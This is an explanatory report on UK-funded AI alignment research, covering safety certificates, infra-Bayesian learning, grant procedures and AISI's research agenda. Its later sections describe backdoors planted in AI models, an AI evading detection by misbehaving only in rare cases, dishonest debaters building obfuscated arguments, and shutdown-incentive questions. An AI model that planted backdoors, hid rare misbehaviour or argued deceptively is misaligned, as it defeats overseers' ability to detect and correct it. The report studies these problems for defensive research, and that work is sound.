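These two statements have almost the same form as the two rules that define the machine. Capucci and Myers show that a certified machine is itself a Moore machine, built from sets in which some members are labelled safe rather than from plain sets. The mathematics for wiring machines together therefore also works for the proofs about them. This mathematics builds on a framework that Myers and Sophie Libkind set out in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025).

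This gives two rules of proof. If every part has a certificate and the wiring passes its own check, the whole system has a certificate. If a detailed system maps onto a simpler one in a way that is consistent with how both behave, a certificate for the simpler system also covers the detailed one.

Engineers often want to know whether a continuously changing system will settle down again after a disturbance. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove that it will without solving the system's equations. *A categorical view on the converse Lyapunov theorem* (2023) calls his method a cornerstone of the field. The method is to find a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. For a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl with friction, that quantity is the ball's energy.

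When there is also an outside input, the score may rise, but only by a limited amount:

rate of change of score ≤ (allowance for the input) − (an amount that grows with the score).

Two water tanks, the upper draining into the lower, show how such proofs combine. Let x and y be the distances of the upper and lower levels from their targets, and let a be the disturbance in the upper tank's inflow. Suppose x changes at the rate a − x, and y at the rate x − y. Let the upper tank's score be x² and the lower tank's be ½y².

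- **Upper tank:** x² changes at the rate 2x(a − x), which is at most a² − x².
- **Lower tank:** ½y² changes at the rate y(x − y), which is at most ½x² − ½y².
- **Both together:** x² + ½y² changes at a rate of at most a² − ½x² − ½y².

The upper tank disturbs the lower one, and the allowance for this disturbance is ½x². The upper tank's score falls by x², so half of that fall covers the allowance and half is left over. Capucci and Myers call the amount each connection uses up "slack", and they add up these amounts as they join more systems. The joined system is stable as long as some of the fall remains.

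If the inflow is never off by more than 0.1, this proof shows that the upper level ends up within about 0.14 of its target and the lower level within 0.2. Solving the equations gives 0.1 for both. The proof's bounds are looser but still correct, which is enough for a safety guarantee.

The proof depends on the choice of scores. With ½x² for the upper tank, the connection offsets the whole fall and the proof fails, even though the tanks are the same. No choice of scores would work if a pump returned all the lower tank's outflow to the upper tank, because any lasting excess inflow would build up forever.

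Control theorists already knew that stable systems remain stable when connected in a chain. Capucci and Myers add a single set of rules for digital machines, random processes and differential equations. This is close to what ARIA asked for in its call, although practical software for checking models this way does not exist yet.

### Certificates for systems that involve chance

In a random system, a useful score is unlikely to fall at every step, but it may still never rise on average. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one, like the fortune of a gambler who never gets favourable odds. If a supermartingale can't be negative, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value.

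Suppose the level in a storage tank starts at mark 3. Every hour it rises by one mark with probability 1/3 or falls by one with probability 2/3, until the tank is empty or overflows at mark 10. If mark n has the score 2ⁿ/1024, overflow scores 1, each rise doubles the score and each fall halves it. The expected next score is (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × ½) = 1 times the current score, so the expected score stays at its starting value of 8/1024. Since overflow scores 1 and no score is negative, the chance of overflow is at most 8/1024, or about 0.78%. The exact chance is about 0.68%.

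A checker only has to confirm one inequality at each mark, rather than follow every possible history of the tank. A single line of algebra can confirm it for infinitely many marks. The same score works for a credal set. If engineers know only that the chance of a rise is at most 1/3, the expected score still never goes up, so the 0.78% limit holds.

Many safety requirements are more complicated than "never overflow". An operator may want every alarm to lead to a reset, however long the plant runs. Computer scientists call a broad class of such requirements ω-regular. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) presented the first supermartingale certificates for this class. It reduces a requirement to conditions of the form "if A happens infinitely often, so does B". The algorithm searches for a controller and its certificate together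 among polynomials of a chosen form, and finds a pair if one of that form exists.

That paper came out in May 2024, before ARIA made its theory awards. Mirco Giacobbe now leads a TA1.1 project on these certificates, and Alessandro Abate leads another on certifying AI agents. The paper's certificates show that a requirement holds with probability 1, whereas ARIA's definition of correctness allows a small chance of harm. Abate, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy moved towards numerical probabilities in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025). A month later, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues presented what were, to their knowledge, the first certificates for the probability of any ω-regular requirement, in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025).

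In July 2026, Abate, Giacobbe, Roy and Sergey Ichtchenko presented "Complete ω-regular supermartingale certificates" at a logic conference, according to the references of *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026). "Complete" normally means that every system that meets the requirement has a certificate of the right kind.

Capucci and Myers plan to extend their rules for joining systems to these certificates, and they thank Giacobbe and Roy for helpful discussions. ARIA's quarterly meetings were meant to encourage such links.

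### Kosoy: learning in a world too big to model

Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which ARIA lists as closed, is the project closest to MIRI's agenda. Kosoy's funding appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes the aim as a theory good enough to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions.

The project studies embedded world-models, and in particular how an agent can learn when the true world may not be on its list of possibilities. This situation is hard to avoid when the world contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game and each assume that the other's strategy comes from some list. The strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it, so if Alice plays a strategy from the list, Bob's best way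 of learning may be one that Alice has ruled out. Finding a natural list that avoids this is called the grain of truth problem, and it is still open.

Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. An imaginary opponent controls the rest and may do anything the hypothesis permits. The agent picks the action with the highest worst-case expected value.

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You bet on red or black, and then someone draws a ball. You win $1 if the ball is yellow or the colour you bet on.

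- **Bet on red:** You win if the ball is red or yellow. The chance is between 1/3 and 1, depending on the mix.
- **Bet on black:** You win if the ball is black or yellow. The chance is 2/3 whatever the mix.

In the worst case, a bet on red is worth $0.33 and a bet on black $0.67, so the agent plans to bet on black. Someone who thought black and yellow balls were equally common would value the two bets equally.

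Now suppose you learn, before betting, that the ball isn't yellow. The obvious way to update is to take the yellow balls out of every possible mix and recalculate. The chance of red is then at least 1/3, but the chance of black could be zero, so red has the better worst case and you would switch to it. It is odd to drop a good plan on this news, because the bet only mattered if the ball wasn't yellow.

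Ordinary credal sets run into this trouble when updated in the obvious way. Infra-Bayesianism avoids it by storing an extra number with each set of probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls this number an offset. In the urn, it is the chance that you would already have won with a yellow ball. If the urn holds B black balls, the offset is (60 − B)/90, and the two bets compare as follows:

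- **Red:** 30/90 + (60 − B)/90, which is 1/3 in the worst case.
- **Black:** B/90 + (60 − B)/90, which is always 2/3.

The agent sticks with black.

Kosoy's recent papers study whether an agent can learn a partial hypothesis by trial and error. They mostly use bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, or "arms", and sees what happens. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis finished just before ARIA's first deadline, each arm has an unknown credal set instead of a fixed probability of paying out. In each round, an opponent can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set.

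The measure of success is regret. Let V be the best average reward that someone who knew all the credal sets could guarantee. Over T rounds,

regret = T × V − (the learner's expected total reward).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and the learner ends up doing about as well as someone who knew the sets from the start.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended this to a much wider range of problems. One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move, but people's behaviour fits only a set of distributions and may change in response to the robot. Appel and Kosoy found a quantity that separates problems an agent can learn from those it can't, where learning means that regret grows as some power of T below 1. In one standard type of problem, they cut the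 growth of regret from T^(2/3) to about √T. Ignoring other factors, that reduces regret over a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000.

Their method works like a prediction market, an idea they credit partly to Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction. Each hypothesis acts as a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning until it had more money than the whole market contains, which is impossible. The odds must therefore eventually agree with the true hypothesis. Another bettor profits whenever the market's reward estimates are too high.

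Appel and Kosoy partly answer the concern that reasoning from the worst case may make agents timid. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner eventually does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If people reliably help a robot, and some hypothesis describes this, the robot will benefit, but it has no guarantee of benefiting from help that no hypothesis describes.

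Appel and Kosoy left open whether a computer could run such a learner in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak answered this for one case in October 2026. In their setting the arms and outcomes each form a ball, and linear equations link an arm to its possible average outcomes. The simpler of their two algorithms works like this:

1. Keep an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of the combinations of arm and average outcome that the learner currently treats as possible.
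2. Choose the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid has nothing yet for some arm, try that one first.
3. Play the arm many times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

If the average stays inside, the arm's reward was roughly what the learner was counting on, and if it falls outside, the learner has gained new information. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a fixed proportion, so few enlargements are possible. This algorithm's regret grows as T^(2/3), and a refinement that stops unpromising runs early reduces the growth to about √T. Kosoy and Pathak credit the refinement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

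Small changes make the problem intractable. For example, it becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. This is an ordinary case, since a simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Learning can still be hard even with a tool that instantly finds the best action for any known hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step, which seems right, since it shows that fast learning with partial hypotheses is possible, but only for a narrow class of problems.

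*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, June 2025) applies the same idea to prediction. A learner may give several answers at once, and the prediction counts as correct if one of them is right and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds either stays constant, grows as √N, or grows as N, in which case the learner never really learns.

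ARIA paid for only part of this work. Appel and Kosoy also thank MIRI, the Effective Ventures Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation. Kosoy and Pathak thank ARIA and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

### Rosas: what a model can leave out

Fernando Rosas's project at the University of Sussex, still active in August 2026, uses computational mechanics, the study of how much memory a process needs to produce its behaviour. The project's main question is how much of the world a model can leave out. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) uses the philosophical puzzle of a brain in a vat, which couldn't tell where it was if a computer supplied it with the right signals. Similarly, a simulation for testing an AI agent needs only to respond to the agent's actions as the real world would.

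Rosas and colleagues define an agent's interface as the probabilities of what the agent will experience for every sequence of actions. Many world models produce the same interface. No agent, however intelligent, can tell these models apart, and the designer is free to choose among them.

The simplest way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave alike. Two states behave alike if, for every action, they give the same probabilities of each outcome and of moving to each merged group. Suppose a robot moves around a ring of 1,000 rooms, alternately red and blue, and sees only the colour of the room it is in. The red rooms all behave alike, as do the blue ones, so two states can replace the 1,000 without changing what the robot sees.

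Merging doesn't always produce the smallest model. A state may match no other state and still be redundant, because its behaviour is a weighted combination of other states' behaviour. Removing every such redundancy sometimes requires negative weights, such as 2 for one state and −1 for another. Rosas and colleagues show that models with these "quasi-probabilities" can always reach the minimum size. But nobody can simulate a run through the states of such a model, or say what it means to be in a state with probability −1.

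Another kind of model, called the ε-transducer, keeps only what an agent could work out from its own past. It groups histories that lead to the same predictions for every future course of action, and each group becomes a state of the model. Rosas and colleagues proved that any model that uses only past information reduces to the ε-transducer once all equivalent states merge. The ε-transducer therefore marks the limit of what an agent can learn through its interface. They cite Kosoy's work among earlier versions of the idea.

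A tester may also want to start from a disaster and work backwards to the point where things went wrong. Some models can run in reverse, but only if the next state and the latest action determine the probabilities of the previous state, and knowing earlier or later actions would not change them. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for everything, so a designer has to choose between saving memory, studying what the agent can learn, and tracing the causes of failure.

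This is a precise account of abstraction, but it has two limits as a safety tool. The reductions preserve an interface exactly, so they can make a model easier to compute with but not more accurate. Critics of Safeguarded AI mostly doubted that anyone could build an accurate model. The reductions also discard whatever makes no difference to the agent. If a robot's waste poisons a river it never observes, the river may disappear from the model, so the tester has to include such harms among the outcomes from the start.

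Later work in the same line, *From monoliths to modules* (2025), looks at how to split one large model into smaller ones.

### The missing definition

On 24 September 2026, in the month when the programme's common definition was due, ARIA's list of projects named no finished version.

The papers by Capucci and Myers, by Rosas and colleagues, and by Kosoy's group all acknowledge ARIA's support, but none provides that definition. Some of the work may be compatible, because Capucci and Myers's machines include a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its world, which Rosas and colleagues show is a special case of their own model. But Capucci and Myers list this case among those they hope to develop further, and their basic examples treat chance and free choice separately, whereas ARIA had asked for a language that combines the two.

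## How the Alignment Project selects and pays for research

AISI judged each Alignment Project proposal on its own merits and asked for no common product, whereas ARIA wanted its theory projects to together produce a single modelling language. AISI reused most of the procedure of its Challenge Fund, which it had opened in March 2025 for more applied research on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. The Challenge Fund offered at most £200,000 per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, while the Alignment Project usually offered between £50,000 and £1 million.

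### The application

Suppose three mathematicians at a university want £300,000 for a year's work on corrigibility. They hope to find out whether an agent can lack any incentive to interfere with its shutdown button and still build only successors that shut down when the button is pressed.

Applicants start with an eligibility statement. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the host organisation can be in any country but must be an academic institution, a registered non-profit or a company. The lead applicant must have authority to apply on its behalf and agree to background checks.

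Next comes an expression of interest. It allows 500 words for the problem and how to solve it, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget, along with a list of up to five relevant publications or other outputs. The mathematicians might promise the following:

- **Month 3:** Definitions of "successor" and "obeys" for agents with a finite number of choices.
- **Month 6:** A proof or a counterexample for an agent that builds one successor.
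- **Month 9:** A proof or a counterexample for a chain of successors.
- **Month 12:** A paper, and a short guide for AI developers to the designs that the results rule out.

The words "or a counterexample" protect the team if the statement turns out to be false. AISI checks the final report to see whether the researchers achieved every agreed outcome, so a team that had promised only a proof would fall short, even though disproving the statement is a useful result.

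AISI judged expressions of interest on five criteria:

- **Relevance:** The problem is well defined and fits the aims of the Alignment Project.
- **Feasibility:** The methods, timetable and budget are realistic, and the plan deals with the main risks.
- **Innovation:** The work goes beyond small improvements to what exists.
- **Actionability:** The outputs are tangible, and the proposal explains how they will reach people who can use them.
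- **Capacity:** The team has the skills and track record to do the work with the resources it requests.

A proposal had to meet all five criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a list of answers to applicants. But ARIA was willing to fund a proposal that was weak on some criteria if it filled a gap.

Actionability is probably the hardest criterion for foundational work to meet. Developers can't directly apply a theorem about shutdown buttons, so the mathematicians would be wise to offer them a guide. A proposal on logical uncertainty would need a longer argument to show how its theorems could make an AI system safer. When an applicant asked whether AISI preferred theoretical or empirical studies, AISI answered, "No preference; both are viable." It also accepted research papers as deliverables and said that it would not favour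 immediate impact over long-term effects. Theory was clearly eligible, but the criteria gave an advantage to theory with a visible use.

The call was open from 30 July to 10 September 2025 and drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute had planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September. If it kept to that date, its reviewers had one week to review up to 960,000 words of problem statements, timelines and budgets. They shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight. The other applicants received no individual feedback.

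### Research Sponsors and the panel

AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a Research Sponsor, an AISI researcher who helped turn the short proposal into a full one. The guidance allowed four weeks for this, up to 15 October, although AISI told applicants elsewhere that it typically took three weeks. The sponsor could help narrow the question, criticise the methods, point out risks and match the budget to the work. For the corrigibility project, a sponsor might suggest dropping the chain of successors and spending the extra months on the single-successor case.

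The sponsor had no vote on which proposals were funded. AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal may well want it to win. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. At ARIA, by contrast, the Programme Director both recommends projects and negotiates their milestones.

AISI only partly separated the roles. Research Sponsors had also reviewed the expressions of interest, and most applicants were rejected at that stage. About 13% of applications reached the shortlist, but 59% of shortlisted proposals won funding. Applicants also had good reason to accept a sponsor's suggestions, because the sponsor worked for the funder and the funding decision was still to come. Those suggestions probably made many proposals clearer, but they may also have drawn some towards problems that AISI's own researchers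 found interesting.

AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November, and announced the grants publicly on 20 February 2026. There were 60 grants, so the success rate was at most 7.5%. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's announcement.

The average is £450,000 per project if £27 million is divided among 60 projects. This is only a rough guide to the size of a grant because AISI later described the number of projects as "over 60", and the total may include computing credits as well as cash.

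Successful applicants had two weeks to sign a funding agreement, which AISI said was typically not negotiable. They were then supposed to start work within another two weeks. At a webinar in August 2025, applicants pointed out that nobody can recruit a researcher that quickly. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into the timetable, and that it would try to accommodate a start as late as March 2026.

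Project length was another difficulty. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. Four months is very little time for mathematics. One of ARIA's theory teams would only just have passed its first milestone by then. AISI gave no reason for the shorter period, but a four-month project starting in late November would end just before the government's financial year closes on 31 March. The recommendation was not a strict limit, but if AISI followed it, a year-long theory project would have needed money from one of AISI's partners.

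### Payment in arrears

AISI pays monthly in arrears, provided the team reports on its milestones. In exceptional cases, it may make one payment in advance.

When an applicant asked about milestone-based payments for long projects, AISI repeated its rule that grantees claim their costs monthly, so reaching a milestone does not trigger a separate payment. Mathematicians working on a six-month proof would claim each month's costs instead of receiving a lump sum for the proof. They would also report their progress every month, including months when no milestone was due.

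AISI's guidance has no general rule for months when a team misses a milestone. This is a serious gap for theorists, who often can't predict when they will finish a proof. What happens then depends largely on the individual agreement and on the Research Sponsor, who typically speaks to the team every month. AISI promised only that reporting would be proportionate to the project's length and value.

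The £300,000 project costs £25,000 a month. Suppose work starts in January, the university sends its first report at the beginning of February, and AISI pays at the end of that month. By then the university has spent £50,000 and received nothing. The first payment brings the gap down to £25,000, March's costs bring it back up to £50,000, and so on until the project ends. Every extra month that AISI takes to pay adds another £25,000:

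| Months of work before the first payment arrives | Costs the host must carry |
|---|---|
| 1 | £25,000 |
| 2 | £50,000 |
| 3 | £75,000 |
| 12 (payment only on completion) | £300,000 |

Borrowing £50,000 for a year at 6% interest would cost £3,000, or 1% of a £300,000 grant. That is a minor nuisance for a university, but a non-profit with £40,000 in the bank and no lender couldn't start the project. Even a researcher working alone on a £100,000 grant would need almost £17,000 to cover the first two months.

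In an earlier grant scheme, the AI Security Institute paid recipients only after a project was complete, which is close to the arrangement in the last row of the table. It switched to monthly payments after applicants complained, mainly to help smaller organisations with cash flow.

The money comes late, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* promises 100% of eligible costs, including salaries, travel, software, computing and a share of the host's rent and administration. Lobbying, staff training and equipment meant mainly for use after the project are not eligible. The grant can pay a PhD student for work on the project but is not intended to support a whole four-year PhD.

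Another applicant asked whether the money was an unrestricted gift or a contract. AISI answered that it was a grant, which is "typically distinct from both". In practice it is much further from a gift than MIRI's general support was, because the funding agreement sets deliverables, monitoring and a payment schedule. Several other terms limit the recipient's freedom:

- **Unfinished work:** If a team can't complete its project, the funders hold a formal review. They may end the funding or ask for part of it back unless the team has valid reasons.
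- **Moving university:** The agreement ends if the applicant changes university. ARIA gives its recipients 60 days to propose a successor or arrange a transfer.
- **Ownership:** Recipients own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it and to pass that right on to others.
- **Publication:** AISI expected to settle any restrictions case by case, and warned that private investors might have concerns about commercial or sensitive information.

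The possibility of a refund matters more when funding is paid in arrears. A small host could pay two months of salaries before receiving any money, and later have to return some of what it received.

### Researchers without an institution

Independent researchers have done a good deal of the work in agent foundations. AISI's basic rules seemed to exclude them, because a lead applicant had to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. Most PhD students could take part but not lead, since their universities don't employ them.

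AISI softened its guidance on team size and independent researchers after the webinar. It told applicants that teams of one or two could apply, that it had no preference for larger teams, and that it would usually pair an independent researcher with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. AISI published these answers on 13 August, the last day for sending questions and four weeks before the deadline.

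Under this arrangement, a mathematician working alone does not have to keep accounts or wait for payment. But an organisation must be willing to do the paperwork, pay the researcher before AISI reimburses it, and take responsibility for a project it did not design. AISI judged people changing careers case by case, but told them that approval was less likely without evidence of previous successful work in the field.

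### Whose money it is

AISI leads the Alignment Project, and its department's website handles the applications, but much of the money comes from elsewhere. The backers that the UK AI Security Institute lists fall into four groups:

| Type of backer | From the launch in 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI; the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with the research organisation CIFAR; UK Research and Innovation; ARIA | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
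| Technology companies | Anthropic; Amazon Web Services | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Philanthropic funders | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Investment funds | Safe AI Fund | Sympatico Ventures |

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million fund and nearly half of the £12 million that the new partners brought. The private share of the fund is therefore at least a fifth, and higher if Microsoft, Anthropic or the philanthropic funders gave any cash. Some of the public money comes from outside the UK.

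Each partner may score applications by its own criteria, and some pay on their own terms instead of simply contributing to a common fund. For example, CIFAR announced grants of $165,000 (presumably Canadian dollars) for one year, with a possible second year, in *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project*. These grants are far below the average for the fund as a whole.

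AISI explained that companies that apply might receive venture capital instead of a grant, which means giving an investor a share of the business. Under British subsidy rules, any organisation that sells goods or services in a market is ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public support over three financial years. These conditions suit a start-up selling a safety tool much better than a small group proving theorems.

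"Government-led" is therefore more accurate than "government funding", since a public body wrote the rules, ran the competition and organised the review. The distinction matters because two of the funders, OpenAI and Anthropic, build the systems that this research is supposed to make safe. A company may prefer work it can use soon, or work that doesn't cast doubt on its methods. There is no sign that such preferences affected the 2025 round, and the independent panel offers some protection. But if each funder can apply its own criteria, the panel can't make a company pay for research it doesn't want.

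One of the project's 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board. This raises a question about conflicts of interest. AISI says the board guides the project's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing who gets grants, and its rules require reviewers to consider conflicts of interest.

The board also offers theorists some encouragement. In their statements of support, two of its seven members, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised research that aims at provable guarantees.

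### The second round

When AISI announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. In March, its *Our priority research areas* still gave summer as the expected date. By August, AISI no longer expected a summer opening and referred researchers to its grants page. In May, that page had listed only the Challenge Fund and an older programme on AI's risks to society, which had closed after choosing 20 projects.

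AISI did not explain the change, but the first round may have used up the whole fund, in which case a second would have needed new money. In February, when AISI still expected a second round, it described the £27 million as the total "available for alignment research". By August it described "over £27 million" as the amount awarded in the first round.

New money for AI did arrive in the autumn. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced an AI package that Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, put at more than £600 million. Not all of it was for security. The security measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) come to £415 million:

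- **Biological threats:** £165 million, including £100 million for a new laboratory.
- **AISI:** £120 million.
- **Finding weaknesses in computer systems:** £70 million for a new national centre.
- **Cyber defence using AI agents:** £60 million.

AISI's share is more than four times as large as the whole Alignment Project. The Treasury said the money was for testing and research, including testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The research could include another round of alignment grants, but the Treasury's list of security measures does not mention one.

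The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a similar account on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), where he called for international agreement on four principles. The first, that AI does what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong, is close to a definition of alignment and corrigibility. But he said the £500 million that the Budget had added for AI safety and cyber security would be used to test advanced AI, improve cyber defences, and protect schools, hospitals and councils.

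## What the Alignment Project asked for and what it funded

AISI published a research agenda when it opened the Alignment Project, but applicants could also propose work outside the agenda. Projects had to help contain AI systems that might try to do harm, or help design systems that would not try to. My Research Connect's funding notice, *AISI Alignment Project*, lists the fields from most theoretical to most empirical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), cognitive science, interpretability (the study of AI models' inner workings), and benchmark design.

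AISI organised the agenda by academic discipline so that newcomers could go straight to the part they knew. Geoffrey Irving of AISI advertised the fund on a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) wrote that a core theme was to bring in more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification, including people who had never worked on AI safety. AISI also deliberately favoured areas it thought safety researchers underrated, according to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*.

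The agenda lists ten sub-problems on improving a single method, debate, but only a few general questions for some fields. The AI Security Institute told applicants not to read this as a ranking, because much of the variation came from what its own researchers and their collaborators had worked on.

### Four problems from the agenda

**Cryptography.** A backdoor is a hidden change that makes an AI system misbehave when it receives a particular input. According to UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a central theoretical challenge concerning backdoors is to determine whether there is a natural class of programs that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

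Paul Christiano and colleagues, whose 2024 work AISI recommends, define defence through a game. An attacker changes a program's answer on one randomly chosen input and on very few others. A defender then receives a program and an input, and has to say whether the input is a trigger. A class of programs is easy to learn if a fast algorithm can use examples of a program's answers to find a rule that is probably approximately correct.

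A class that is easy to learn is also easy to defend. The defender runs the suspect program on random inputs, learns a fresh copy from the answers, and compares the two on the suspect input. The copy is very unlikely to contain the backdoor, so a disagreement reveals it. But for a large AI model, learning a fresh copy could mean retraining the model. AISI wanted an example of a class where learning a copy is infeasible but a faster defence still works. A solution would describe the class, give a fast defence, and prove that no fast learner exists, probably by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption.

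Some backdoors may be impossible to find in advance. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, now an adviser to the project, and colleagues showed how to plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Their method needs a network with a special structure that uses cosine functions, and AISI asked whether anyone could do the same with fewer restrictions.

**Economics.** In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do gets the best guaranteed result by paying the worker a fixed share of the revenue. Suppose the share is half, and the employer knows of one thing the worker could do, which brings in £100 and costs the worker £25 in effort. The worker would gain £25 from doing it, so they will do something else only if they gain at least £25 from that. Their half of the revenue must then be at least £25, and so must the employer's half. The employer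 therefore gets at least £25 whatever the worker does.

The result assumes that no available action could severely harm the employer. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* calls this assumption unsuitable for AI. Suppose the worker finds an effortless gamble with a 50% chance of bringing in £200 and a 50% chance of bankrupting the firm. If pay can't fall below zero, the gamble is worth £50 to the worker, who takes it. A solution would be a rule for rewarding or restricting an AI system, with a proof that no other rule gives a better trade-off between usefulness and the chance of serious harm, even when the system can do things its designers never considered.

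**Probabilistic methods.** An AI system might evade detection by misbehaving only in rare cases that its overseers were sure to miss. If it misbehaves once in a billion uses, a million random tests will find nothing 99.9% of the time. You would need about three billion clean tests to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* therefore calls for ways to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given property when that probability is too small for random sampling. Researchers are given the exact model and input distribution, and can compare methods on existing benchmarks. A solution would be an algorithm that produces accurate estimates with a feasible amount of computation, presumably by using the model's internals instead of only its outputs.

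The same part of the agenda includes the more foundational question of which kinds of logic allow sound reasoning under logical uncertainty. AISI hoped that better ways of translating between ordinary and formal language would also help Safeguarded AI.

**Learning theory.** People care about things an AI system may never observe directly, such as suffering. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* suggests treating the world as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts on a hidden state and sees only clues about it. A function R* gives the true value of each hidden state. The agent receives observations, chooses actions, and occasionally gets a rating from a person. The problem is to determine when this is enough to work out R*.

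Suppose a hospital robot senses only whether a ward is quiet. The ward may be quiet because the patients are well, which people value at 10, or because someone has disconnected the alarms, which they value at −100. If the people who rate the robot also know only whether the ward is quiet, swapping the two values would produce the same data, so no amount of data could show which value belongs to which cause. The robot might be able to tell if it could look inside, or if a nurse who had been inside gave some of the ratings.

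A full solution would state exactly which observations, actions and ratings are enough to identify R*, and how many ratings the agent needs. Where R* can't be identified, AISI suggested looking for lower and upper limits close enough together to rule out catastrophic actions. In the hospital, limits of −100 and 10 for every quiet ward would be correct but useless, because the robot would have to treat each ward as a possible disaster. ARIA's gatekeeper has a similar problem when its world model allows too many outcomes.

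AISI's questions on learning theory draw heavily on Vanessa Kosoy's work. One is whether ambiguous online learning, in which a learner may give several predictions at once, extends to deep networks. AISI also asks for an algorithm that learns well even though some mistakes are irreversible and the true world may not be among its hypotheses. The section ends with questions about inner alignment and agent foundations, including which guarantees still hold when an agent is part of its environment and the environment can modify it.

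### Debate

AISI's most detailed questions are in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They concern scalable oversight, which means rewarding an AI system correctly for work that people can't efficiently judge. In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The systems learn by playing this zero-sum game against each other.

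Suppose an AI system writes a program of 100,000 lines and claims it has no security holes. A person can't check the whole program, but if an opposing system points to a hole in line 40,212, the person may need to check only that line. Irving and colleagues supported this idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can do only limited checking can settle problems in the class NP by reading a single written proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which most experts believe is a larger class.

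Real debaters are not perfect. A dishonest one can break a false claim into 1,000 plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, such that neither debater can find an error. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still lose, because it can't show the judge a mistake.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* concentrates on a protocol from 2025, prover-estimator debate, that tries to solve this. The players have different jobs:

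1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability.
3. The prover chooses a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach something a person can check. The person's verdict determines their rewards.

If the estimator suspects that one of the 1,000 steps is wrong, it can give each step a probability of 99.9% without finding the mistake. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is then only about 37%. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so it can't pick out a step where 99.9% is clearly too low.

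This is a problem for honest provers. Suppose all 1,000 steps are correct, but the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%. The prover would have to show that the true figure is 100%, and the difference may be too small to establish. The protocol's main theorem therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the claims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion.

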